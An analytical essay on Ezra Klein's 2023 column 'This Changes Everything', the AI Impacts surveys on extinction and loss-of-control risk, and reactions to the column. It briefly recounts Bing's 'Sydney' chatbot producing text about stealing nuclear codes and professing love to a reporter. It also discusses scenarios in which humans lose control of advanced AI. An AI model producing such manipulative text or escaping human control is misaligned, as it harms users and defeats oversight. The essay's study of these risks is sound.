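# Ezra Klein's 2023 column "This Changes Everything" and its argument about the pace of AI

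## What does "This Changes Everything" argue?

"This Changes Everything" is an opinion column by the American journalist Ezra Klein, published in the New York Times on 12 March 2023. Klein argues that AI is changing faster than societies and their institutions can deliberate and adapt. He concludes that people must either adapt faster or collectively agree on an enforceable slowdown in AI development that binds companies and countries.

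Klein became known for explaining policy. He ran Wonkblog at the Washington Post, co-founded the news site Vox in 2014, and later joined the Times, where he writes a column and hosts an interview podcast, *The Ezra Klein Show*. In 2018 he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he began meeting regularly with people who build AI systems. His podcast covered AI well before chatbots became popular. *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, announces a June 2021 episode about Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, which Klein called the best book he had read on the technical and moral questions of AI. Other guests included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a critic of the field.

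The column appeared little more than three months after chatbots became a mass product. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by January it had 100 million monthly users, according to an estimate by the bank UBS reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). In early February Google announced a rival, Bard, and within days Microsoft showed a chatbot for its search engine Bing (CNN, 2023).

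Klein had written about Microsoft's chatbot in an earlier Times column, published on 26 February and reprinted by the site Portside as *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?* (Klein, 2023). Kevin Roose, a Times reporter, had talked with the chatbot for two hours, and under the name Sydney it had produced text about stealing nuclear codes and declarations of love for Roose. Klein found the exchange less eerie than other readers did, because the system predicts text, Roose had asked about its "shadow self", and human writers have produced countless stories about sinister machines. He worried more about whom such systems would serve. He feared persuasive chatbots paid for by advertisers and given access to personal data, and said he would feel better about an assistant with a monthly fee. He doubted that the market would produce one on its own, because systems funded by advertising might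 collect more data and so outperform the rest.

In that earlier column, Klein wrote that if governments wait too long, the winning companies will have the money and users to resist any real regulation. That danger comes from companies entrenching themselves, and it would exist even if the technology stopped improving. Two weeks later, "This Changes Everything" focused on the speed of the technology itself.

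### The speed of change

The March column begins with a 2018 remark by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that AI is more profound than fire or electricity. Klein asks readers to suppose for a few minutes that Pichai is right. He says people expect tomorrow to resemble today, and they are nearly always right about tomorrow and usually right about next year. He thinks this expectation now fails over 10 or 20 years.

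This step proves little on its own. If each year kept 97 percent of the year before, only 54 percent would remain after twenty years, so ordinary slow change also defeats the expectation over two decades. Klein needs a reason to think that AI is unusually fast, and he finds it in the improvement curve. *Is the hype over A.I. justified?* (Bownds, 2023), a personal blog post, reprints long extracts from the column, starting with the quotation Klein uses to support this claim. In it, Paul Christiano, a researcher who left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, wrote in 2022 that intellectuals at large wildly overestimate how long AI will take to go from "large impact on the world" to "unrecognizably transformed world". He thought this was more likely to take years than decades, and saw a real chance that it would take months.

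The interval Christiano describes starts once AI already has a large impact, and he doesn't say when that will be. A reader could accept his claim and still expect the interval to start in 2050. The original post, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, is a numbered list of responses to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer far more pessimistic about AI than Christiano, and the claim appears there with hardly any argument to support it. Other items in the list would have supported Klein's argument better. Christiano writes that catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon, that there may be no warning beforehand, and that AI's share of intellectual work could grow from a tiny minority to a large majority over a few years. Together these make a decent case for preparing early, because if the interval is short and people may not recognise its start, a society that waits for the start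 will have little time left. They do not establish that the interval had started by March 2023. Christiano also rejects the idea of a sudden leap and expects AI to become gradually better at improving itself.

Klein's narrower claim, that the systems were improving, gained support within two days, when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, described the competition at the time as increasingly heated. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, the model scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10 percent. OpenAI added that the difference could be subtle in casual conversation and that GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors. The jump in exam scores is good evidence that the systems were improving quickly. It is weaker evidence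 of impact on the world, which is where Christiano's interval begins and which depends on what people do with the model.

Klein turns from the curve to the first weeks of Covid, when lockdowns were clearly coming but daily life went on as usual, and anyone who told relatives to stock up sounded unhinged. Governments then had to change policy as fast as the virus replicated. Klein suspects that this haste caused some of the pandemic's lasting political and social damage. If cases double every three days, a parliament that debates for two weeks will vote on an outbreak about twenty-five times the size of the one it began debating. Klein concludes that human deliberation has a natural pace, and that much breaks when people lack the time for it.

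This is persuasive about institutions, but the column gives no measure of AI's pace comparable to a doubling time. Klein states his conclusion as a conditional: societies need to respond faster if the technology is going to move this fast. If AI progress plateaued, his account of deliberation would still hold, but the urgency would be gone. He seems to have known how much his argument depends on the forecast. The notes to The New York Times' *My View on A.I.*, the audio version that his podcast released on 19 March, describe the present as a potentially brief interregnum before change accelerates to a rate "far faster than is safe for society".

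The comparison with Covid has another weakness. A virus spreads without anyone choosing it, but the spread of a technology into actual use, called diffusion, depends on people, firms and governments deciding to adopt it. Individuals can decide quickly, as they did with ChatGPT. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, checked the claim that its growth set a record and judged the growth an outlier, though slower than that of the phone game Pokémon GO. But trying a free chatbot takes a person a few minutes, while a court that wants one to draft its rulings has to change its procedures first. The institutional slowness that Klein fears therefore also slows the spread of AI, whereas an institution can't slow a virus by failing to act.

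The brake is only partial, because people who never chose to use AI still face the scams, political messages and cheaper competitors that result from other people's choices. Covid also supports a gloomier lesson than the one Klein takes from it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says he was "50-50" in 2019 on whether humanity would rise to a novel challenge with very large stakes, and that the pandemic lowered his confidence. He also thinks the world might respond in a totally unproductive way to a risk that everyone acknowledged. If he is right, governments could waste the extra time a slowdown gives them.

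### The people who build it

Klein next draws on his conversations with AI developers. He says the ones he knows live with an altered sense of time and consequence, and that many fear what they are making. He cites a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was a 10 percent chance that human inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. He also borrows a comparison from Ross Douthat, a fellow Times columnist, who likens AI development to a summoning in which programmers cast a spell with no idea what will come through the portal. When Klein asks the developers why they carry on, many answer that they feel a responsibility to bring a new form of intelligence into the world.

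Klein grants that anyone can describe in outline what the systems do, which is to predict the next word in a sentence or the next element of an image, but the details are much harder to understand. O'Gieblyn observes in *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, a book on technology and the self, that a printout of everything a network does between input and output would run to billions of arithmetic operations, which nobody could understand as an explanation. Klein adds that developers have trained the systems to present themselves as human, so they seem more like people as their workings grow more alien. He calls the resulting world "weird", in a sense he takes from *High Weirdness* (Davis, 2019), a study of psychedelic spirituality in the 1970s. Davis uses the word for things that depart from informed expectation and challenge the established explanations.

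O'Gieblyn's printout is a weaker argument than it looks, because a weather forecast also consists of billions of sums that no one could read through. Meteorologists still understand the forecast because people wrote the equations behind it. Language models are harder to understand because training sets their numbers and nobody writes the equations. Still, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from models that had used one ten-thousandth of the computing power, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models that had used one-thousandth. OpenAI also conceded that some capabilities remain hard to predict. The developers therefore knew roughly how strong the model would be, but much less about which particular things it would be able to do. Douthat's portal fairly describes their uncertainty about specific abilities, but it exaggerates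 their uncertainty about the model's overall strength.

Klein considers the objection that people who work too close to a technology may lose perspective, as happened with cryptocurrency, where those nearest the code believed the largest promises. AI might be taking crypto's place in attracting investors, idealists and swindlers. He answers that crypto was always a story about an unlikely future, while AI's effects are already visible. A DeepMind system had predicted the structures of tens of thousands of proteins, and some people had already taken chatbots as companions. These examples show that AI has substance, but they don't settle whether its builders misjudge how fast it will advance. Products that work can also attract inflated forecasts, and the claim about pace depends on those forecasts.

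### Races, restraint and the two responses

Klein argues that developers who fear the outcome don't stop because of competition among the large technology companies and between the United States and China. Amid this competition, he writes, the suggestion to go slower "has come to seem childish". In an extract that Bownds reprinted, Klein writes, "If one country hits pause, the others will push harder." He argues that this fatalism then becomes a justification for going faster.

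This trap is a prisoner's dilemma, although Klein does not describe it in those terms. Suppose each company ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as racing while the others hold back, all holding back, all racing, and holding back alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the others do, so they all race, even though each would prefer that all held back. Promises to hold back do not help, because each company still gains by breaking its own, but a penalty larger than that gain would. This explains why Klein asks for an enforceable decision rather than just an agreement.

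Klein quotes Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher who also led the 2022 survey, to show how people talk themselves out of restraint. In the quotation, people who think they might build a "god-machine" and remake the world as a paradise dismiss the idea of coordinating a slowdown, saying they "aren't delusional". In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) gives those words to "some people" in an invented dialogue, then says the view seems to be an error. Klein understands this and calls the view "illogic", but a hurried reader of the column could mistake it for Grace's own.

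Grace is much more hopeful than Klein about what restraint requires. Societies have often held back valuable technologies out of caution. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, and countries have largely avoided human cloning without any explicit agreement. Slowing AI could mean redirecting research money, stigmatizing reckless projects, or setting rules among laboratories about when to pause. Grace also disputes the ranking of outcomes that creates the trap. A company that believed its machine would probably destroy the world would gain nothing by building it first, so persuasion might achieve some of the restraint that Klein would leave to enforcement.

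It is unclear how far these precedents apply to AI. Grace is guessing about the technologies' economic value, and few of them combined large profits with a contest between great powers. Nuclear weapons did involve such a contest, and the restraint Grace mentions, non-proliferation, relies on a treaty and inspectors. This supports Klein's argument, at least about the race between countries.

Klein concludes that humanity must adapt faster or "a collective, enforceable decision must be made to slow the development" of AI, and that even doing both may not be enough. If his premises hold, these are nearly the only options, because the gap between the pace of AI and the pace of human adaptation closes only if adaptation speeds up or AI slows down. AI could also slow down without any decision, through technical limits or slow adoption, but Klein says little about that possibility.

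Klein's column proposes no law, agency, licence or treaty for either response, and it doesn't explain how humanity could begin to adapt. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Klein said he would slow AI "through forcing it to be better", with requirements that companies must meet before releasing a product. He thought that openly demanding a slowdown was a weak political position. In the column, he mainly urges readers not to put these systems out of mind. He admits that the possibilities feel weird to him too, and ends with Davis's line that skepticism "makes a great grand vizier, but a lousy lord".

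Most of the argument holds without the 10 percent figure. The improvement curve, the limits of deliberation and the races do not depend on it, and the loss of many jobs or a flood of persuasive machines would also call for time to think. The figure does affect how much delay is worth. Societies usually learn about a new technology by letting it fail and repairing the damage, which is less burdensome than a worldwide slowdown as long as repair is possible, as it would not be after extinction. Without that prospect, Klein would need to point to some other harm that is hard to undo. His February column had already described one, in which companies grow too rich and too widely used for any legislature to regulate.

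## What did the survey behind the 10 percent figure find?

Between June and August 2022, Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran the survey that Klein cites. According to *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Of these, 17 percent (738 people) replied, some only in part. To keep the survey short, they gave each person a random selection of the questions, so most questions have far fewer than 738 answers.

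Three of the questions concern catastrophe:

- The long-run question told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".
- The extinction question made no such assumption. It asked how likely "future AI advances" were to bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
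- The control question asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This is the question that Klein quotes.

AI Impacts asked all three questions again in October 2023, this time with 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. The table shows the results for both years, most of them from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

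| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median | Mean | Answers, 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run ("extremely bad") | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

In 2022, 48 percent of those who answered the long-run question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, while 25 percent gave it no chance. Klein's 10 percent is a probability, the median answer to the control question, rather than a share of respondents like the 48 percent. Four days before the column appeared, Grace (2023) warned against confusing the two kinds of figure in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, explaining that a median of 5 percent does not mean that 5 percent of researchers expect disaster.

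The median answer to the long-run question was 5 percent, although the mean was 14 percent and nearly half the respondents said 10 percent or more. An invented group of 25 people shows how these figures can fit together. Six people answer 0, seven answer 5, six answer 10, three answer 25 and three answer 60. The thirteenth answer in order of size, which is the median, is 5, and twelve people, or 48 percent, say 10 or more. The answers add up to 350, so the mean is 14, and the three people who said 60 account for more than half of the total. If one person changed from 5 to 10, the median would double, while the mean would rise by only 0.2. In the real survey, Grace found that 9 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50 percent or more, up from 3 percent in 2016.

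### Why the narrower risk got the higher number

The median answer to the control question was twice as high as the median answer to the extinction question, even though the event in the control question cannot be more probable. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the control question covers a special case of the extinction question.

One of the two explanations AI Impacts offers is chance. Different random groups answered the two questions, so the result doesn't require anyone to have contradicted themselves. Grace (2022) added that the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent, so a few answers could move it from one to the other. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin counts 81 of the 162 respondents to the control question, exactly half, at 10 percent or more.

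The other explanation is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture. An earthquake that causes a deadly flood in California can seem more likely than a deadly flood somewhere in North America, because the earthquake makes the flood easier to imagine. Similarly, machines escaping human control are easier to picture than "future AI advances" because they are part of a familiar story.

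The 2023 survey makes chance look like the weaker explanation for the gap between the answers to the two questions. Four times as many people answered the control question as in 2022, and nearly nine times as many answered the extinction question, but the medians were still 10 and 5 percent. In 2022 the means differed by 4.8 points, about 1.8 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between samples like these), so chance could explain the gap. In 2023 they differed by 3.2 points, but because the samples were larger, this was about 2.7 times the standard error. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. The wording probably affected the answers, although the results can't show whether people overestimated the risk in the control question or underestimated it in the extinction question.

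Klein quoted the higher of the two figures. A median of 5 percent would have supported his argument almost as well, since few people would accept a one-in-twenty chance of extinction either. The difference matters more to anyone using the number in a calculation, because changing a few words in the question doubled the median.

### What the figure can do for Klein's argument

Klein reports the wording of the control question accurately, but when he asks whether readers would work on such a technology, he describes the outcome only as wiping out humanity. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, which replies to critics, Grace concedes that the survey does not show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in their written comments.

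His question also conflates two groups. The developers he describes work in the Bay Area on the most advanced systems, but the survey went to conference authors in general, including people whose research has little to do with chatbots. Their answers show that concern was common in the field, but not how worried those developers were. Klein has to rely on his own conversations for that.

It is also unclear whether the respondents would act on their numbers. In *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant quotes the complaint that machine-learning researchers' public behaviour seems "wildly out of step" with half of them seeing at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Klein would explain the mismatch by competition and by the builders' sense of responsibility. Alternatively, many respondents may have entered a rough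 guess and thought no more about it.

The respondents were also hopeful. On average they gave a 24 percent chance to an extremely good outcome and 26 percent to one that was good on balance, against 17 percent for bad on balance and 14 percent for extremely bad. Sundin points out that 110 people gave an extremely good outcome at least even odds, while only 50 did so for an extremely bad one. He thinks the survey could just as easily have produced headlines about paradise. Someone who thought the benefits and extinction were both fairly likely would still have a reason to want a slowdown if it prevented extinction and only delayed the benefits. That reason is weaker if the delay itself does harm, for instance because people die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure.

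The survey fits Klein's argument worst on timing. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059, assuming no serious disruption to science. The median respondent saw only a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of such machines arriving, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. Christiano expected a much faster transformation, one that would take years rather than decades. If Klein had relied on the survey for the speed of change as well as the danger, instead of turning to Christiano for the speed, he would have described a grave risk that was probably decades away. He could still have argued for early preparation, because the same forecast gave a 10 percent chance of such machines by 2029.

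### Objections to the method

Sundin mainly objects that only 162 of the 4,271 people contacted answered the control question, which he calls a 4 percent response rate. He recommends a 2023 fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who also examined the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction and found the survey unconvincing.

The 4 percent figure does not separate people who declined to answer from people who never saw the question. According to AI Impacts, 96 percent of those who saw a typical question in the 2023 survey answered it. Random selection makes a result less precise but does not bias it. With 162 answers, the share of people who answered 10 percent or more could be off by about 8 points either way, which is tolerable for a newspaper column.

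A more serious problem is that 83 percent of those contacted in 2022 did not reply, and they may have been less worried than those who did. Grace tried to reduce this bias by offering most people money, $50 in the final round, and by leaving AI risk out of the invitation. Her best evidence comes from the 2023 survey, in which respondents reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5 percent median for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else. Only about 10 percent described the subject as a particular interest. Unusually high participation by people already worried about AI therefore can't explain the median.

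People may also have stayed away because they disliked the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the 2023 questions and declined because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace thinks such refusals are rare, but her evidence is thin. Of twelve people who gave reasons for declining in 2024, two objected to the likely consequences of such research. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face (not the Mitchell of the fact-check) objected that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics.

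Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the journal version of the 2023 paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that most groups responded at similar rates. The known differences do not all bias the results in the same direction. Women took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of risk.

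Dietterich also objected that some questions told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. This objection applies to the long-run question, which produced the 48 percent figure, but not to the control question, where someone who thought such machines impossible could answer zero.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) didn't ask for probabilities. They asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 what one thing worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs each ranked higher. Of the respondents, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and they criticise AI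 Impacts for treating its respondents as experts who can predict the future.

The two surveys conflict less than this suggests, because someone can see a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud. The newer survey does undermine the idea that extinction preoccupies the field, but it is not clearly the more representative of the two. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of the number of people they invited. Grace uses the 4 percent figure when she compares their response rate with the 15 percent for her own 2023 survey.

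Perhaps nobody can forecast this. Grace and colleagues admit that experts often predict badly, and that their respondents' answers changed with the wording of the questions. They cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which people gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that someone whose real guess was one in a million would have typed 0 or 1, not 5, and that respondents who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. She adds that policymakers have to guess anyway, and that the survey disproves the old assumption that nobody working in AI is worried.

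That last reply is convincing. It supports Klein's use of the survey as evidence of what researchers believe, but it gives no reason to treat 10 percent as the actual probability of disaster.

### Later surveys

In the 2023 survey, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell to 38 percent on the long-run question. The share ranged from 41 to 51 percent on three questions directly about extinction or disempowerment, one of which covered only the next hundred years.

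The forecasts changed more. Respondents now gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 forecast, which AI Impacts had by then recalculated as 2060. Between the two surveys, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Such a large change in little more than a year supports Klein's claim about pace better than the 10 percent figure does, because it suggests that progress had surprised the specialists too. However, the forecasts for the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

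The date also depends on the wording. When the survey asked about machines that could do every occupation, rather than every task, the date for an even chance moved to 2116, although the two events should be nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats this gap as a weakness of expert surveys and notes that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

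The 2023 survey also asked respondents what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Respondents were to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so no company or country would fall behind by slowing down. This assumption removed the race that Klein blames, yet only about a third preferred a slower pace.

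Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but they had still not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by mid-April 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The comparison with 2023 is loose, because favouring a slowdown is not quite the same as feeling most optimistic about one. But if opinion has moved that far, Klein's critics can no longer say that the researchers whose fears he cited mostly reject his remedy.

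## How did readers respond, and did the column change the public debate?

Times readers responded first, in comments under the column that other readers could recommend. The LessWrong forum post *An AI risk argument that resonates with NYTimes readers* and its replies record the most popular comments. The top one, with 910 recommendations, came from a parent whose daughter had overtaken them at a game. The parent wrote that people are now as confident and complacent as the parent was just before that happened, except that the new players' motives are not human.

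The next three comments attacked the industry. One reader (877 recommendations) wrote that the public had never wanted or asked for a technology less. Another (790) thought Pichai's comparison with fire arrogant, because ending poverty matters more. A third (682), who had lived among AI developers, said they carry on for the money, a blunter answer than Klein's. Under a reprint of Klein's *This Changes Everything*, a reader responded to his question about working on a technology that might wipe out humanity by saying that of course people would, since their pension funds already own the industries that are wrecking the climate.

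Recommendations are a poor measure of readers' opinions, because early comments collect more of them and only keen readers vote. Still, many readers who voted seem to have accepted that something was wrong and blamed the companies. They doubted Klein most on the developers' motives. The column also unsettled some people who had ignored the subject. One reader outside AI safety sent it to a friend, called it the scariest article they had read so far, and admitted they had not taken the matter very seriously.

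### Two writers who shared the alarm

Erik Davis, from whom Klein had borrowed the word "weird", wrote about the subject on 11 April in *AI EEEEEEE!!!* (2023), a post in his newsletter, Burning Shore. He had long regarded talk of existential risk as Silicon Valley hype, but six months of research frightened him and changed his mind. He recognised himself in Klein's comparison with early 2020, when some people were babbling to relatives about hand sanitizer.

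Klein had written that he could hardly convey how weird the developers' culture was, so Davis, who lives in San Francisco, tried to describe it. He listed psychedelics, polyamory, Burning Man projects, experiments on body and mind, and a philosophy somewhere between merciless utilitarianism and hedonistic libertarianism. He added that many developers expect a Singularity, a point at which machine intelligence rapidly outpaces human intelligence. He admitted that nobody can say how this culture shapes the technology, but its fatalism worried him. As an example, he cited an essay in which Sam Altman guessed that humanity will either serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or find a way to merge with it. Davis compared giving such people control over AI's release with giving control of public lands to a Christian who sees no point in conservation because he believes the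 rapture is near.

Klein traces the fatalism to competition, while Davis thinks that many developers believed in inevitability anyway. The difference affects the remedy, because a penalty that makes racing less profitable wouldn't change what a believer hopes for. Davis's evidence is thin, though. He relies mostly on one executive's essay and his own knowledge of the local scene, and neither explains why companies in China, with a different culture, were racing too.

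Davis also wrote that almost fifty percent of AI developers see at least a ten percent chance that AI will kill everyone. This looks like a loose version of the 2022 survey's 48 percent figure, which is not the one Klein quoted.

Bill McKibben made a different mistake with the same survey in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*. McKibben, an environmental writer who had published a book against AI and genetic engineering twenty years earlier, took from Klein's reporting that the builders do not understand what happens inside their systems and that "ten percent of them" think the systems might extinguish the species. He mistook a probability for a share of respondents, which made a common, moderate worry look like the belief of a small minority.

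McKibben's argument hardly depends on the number, because he mainly asks what the hurry is. People who defend AI usually mention protein structures, and he replies that scientists would have worked these out without AI in a generation or two. Some patients would die waiting for a drug, but he thinks avoiding extinction is worth that. The numbers support him if a delay makes AI safer. A one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive in 2023. About 60 million people die each year, so that is more than AI could save in a year by preventing every death. If the delay did not lower the risk, it would only lead to more deaths. McKibben does not say what anyone would do with the extra time.

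McKibben also makes an objection that Klein does not. He thinks humans are good enough already, and that art and sport are satisfying because they take effort at the limit of one's ability. People run marathons even though a car would cover the distance faster. Someone could accept this objection even if AI were perfectly safe, and it would justify giving up the technology for good, whereas Klein asks only for more time.

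### The charge of hype

Other writers thought that alarm about powerful machines served the companies that sell them. In May 2023 the Canadian author Naomi Klein, who is not related to Ezra Klein, published an essay on AI in the Guardian, though not as a reply to his column. The newsletter Today in Tabs quotes her argument that when companies call their chatbots' errors "hallucinations", they admit a fault while suggesting that they are creating a living mind. She dismissed promises that AI would fix the climate, improve governments or end drudgery. She argued that AI companies take what people have written and made, turn it into private property, and profit by replacing workers.

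The linguist Emily Bender made a similar criticism of warnings of doom. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* reports that she called the open letter for a pause, published in late March, a "hot mess", partly because such fears make AI companies seem much more powerful than they are. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ezra Klein fairly summarised the complaint as the view that people who warn of superintelligence take part in "a ridiculous hype system" that sends money to a handful of companies and distracts everyone from the harms they should fear.

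Part of this criticism applies to Klein's column. He mentions that police and courts already use AI, then sets such examples aside as "laundry lists of the obvious" that do little to prepare readers for what is coming. A critic could reply that obvious harms still need a remedy, and that talk of summoning demons makes people less likely to look for one. Such talk also makes the products sound powerful. But Klein asks for a slowdown that would cost the companies money, which their publicists would be unlikely to propose, and his warning could be true even if it benefits them.

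Davis had answered this sort of criticism a month before Naomi Klein's essay appeared. He agreed that AI was being heavily hyped and that the current methods might reach a limit. But he thought that people who call chatbots "stochastic parrots", Bender's phrase for systems that string words together without understanding them, avoid the large questions AI raises about intelligence, language and the self. He added that these critics rely on a humanism that is itself dissolving, so they have little chance of stopping anything. This works better against the parrot argument than against the one about money, because a company can take people's work and then their jobs whether or not its chatbot understands a word. Two weeks later, in Burning Shore's *The Weird and the Banal* (2023), Davis conceded that the statistical models behind much modern policing repeat the biases in their data, and that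 language models, too, rearrange existing material.

By then the disagreement was becoming a contest between camps. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an "identity-based conflict" between people concerned about AI's existing social effects and people concerned about possible future dangers. Klein suspected that the two groups would agree on more once they had to write a law together, and some rules would serve both. For example, requiring a company to show how its system reaches a conclusion would let a defendant contest a risk score and a safety researcher check whether the system was deceiving its users.

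### How Klein revised his remedy

Klein kept returning to AI after the column. Within days of GPT-4's release, he interviewed the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper in The Ezra Klein Show's *Freaked Out?* and was still fairly positive about simply slowing AI down. His listeners then sent so many questions about AI that he devoted a 7 April episode to them, *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy* (Klein, 2023). According to its summary, he had mixed feelings about a pause. He worried less about rogue systems than about the incentives of the companies and countries that build them, and he doubted that AI would make productivity soar.

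That doubt seems at odds with the column, since Christiano's "unrecognizably transformed world" would presumably have an unrecognizable economy. Klein developed the doubt in a May column, which Slashdot's *The Problem with the Matrix Theory of AI-Assisted Human Learning* excerpts. He predicted that early AI systems would "do more to distract and entertain than to focus", because they invent facts and so suit video games and song mash-ups better than the work that matters most for growth. Klein did not contradict himself, since a technology can upset politics and private life without raising output. But he had narrowed his claim about pace, and now expected AI to change what people watch and whom they talk to well before it changed how much they produce.

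Klein took a much longer view of jobs. New Savanna's *Ezra Klein reflects on AI* (2023) reprints extracts from the April episode in which he argues that a lot of office work already makes people behave like machines. He thought AI might help societies to value friendship and rest as well as output over 25 to 150 years. He also saw that people who lost their jobs could become poor and be seen as useless while the owners of AI grew rich. He was 38 and did not expect attitudes to work to have changed by the time he was 55. The column's argument about pace applies to values too. If automation took ten years and the change in values took fifty, society would still be judging people by their jobs forty years after those jobs had gone.

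The larger revision came in July, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023). Klein gave more detail on his idea of slowing AI by setting requirements before release, such as a rule that companies must be able to explain how their systems work. No one knew how to do this, so a strict version would have kept the major systems off the market until someone found out. He also favoured legal liability. The maker of a microwave oven is not liable when someone uses it as a club, but is liable if it explodes when a small child presses all the buttons. Similarly, he thought, a model's designers might have to answer for harm they could reasonably have predicted.

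Governments could enforce such measures, but they fall short of the collective decision Klein had called for in March. An American rule about releases would not restrain a Chinese laboratory, so the race between countries would go on. Klein did not oppose an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants, but he found it hard to imagine one working. Uranium is scarce and difficult to enrich, and the world had seen what atomic bombs do, whereas AI may not look dangerous until it is too late. He asked whether anyone would bomb Brazil for building a powerful model. A rule about releases would also let a company train stronger systems and use them privately, although the lost sales would discourage some of that.

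His new position also depends on AI advancing more slowly than he had described in the column. "Policy does not stay ahead of exponential progress curves," he told 80,000 Hours. If AI took off almost vertically, he thought governments could do little but hope. Independent audits would not keep up either, since auditors already did not understand the models well enough, and he feared that a meaningless certificate would reassure people. He considered slower progress more likely, and he was not convinced that the next generation of language models would bring another big jump. Slower progress would leave time to fund public research, hire several hundred experts into government, and get to know the few members of Congress who would matter. These measures would take years to carry out, and they are mostly ways to adapt faster, the other response he had offered in March.

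### A crowded spring

It is hard to isolate the column's influence, because so much else happened within weeks of it.

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin give their talk "The A.I. Dilemma" in San Francisco |
| 12 March | The Times publishes the column |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 24 March | The Times publishes an essay on AI by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari |
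| 29 March | The Future of Life Institute releases an open letter calling for a pause |
| 30 May | AI researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction |

Harris and Raskin, two critics of social media, cited the 2022 survey three days before Klein did. They told their audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction from a failure to control AI, and asked who would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. AI Impacts lists ten notable works that cite the survey. Five are from the Times, including Klein's column and the Piper interview, and four others are from Bloomberg, Vox, The Economist and Politico. In a newsletter, AI Impacts (2023) also mentions NBC's evening news. Klein clearly helped publicize the survey, but Harris and Raskin found it without him, and the others may have too.

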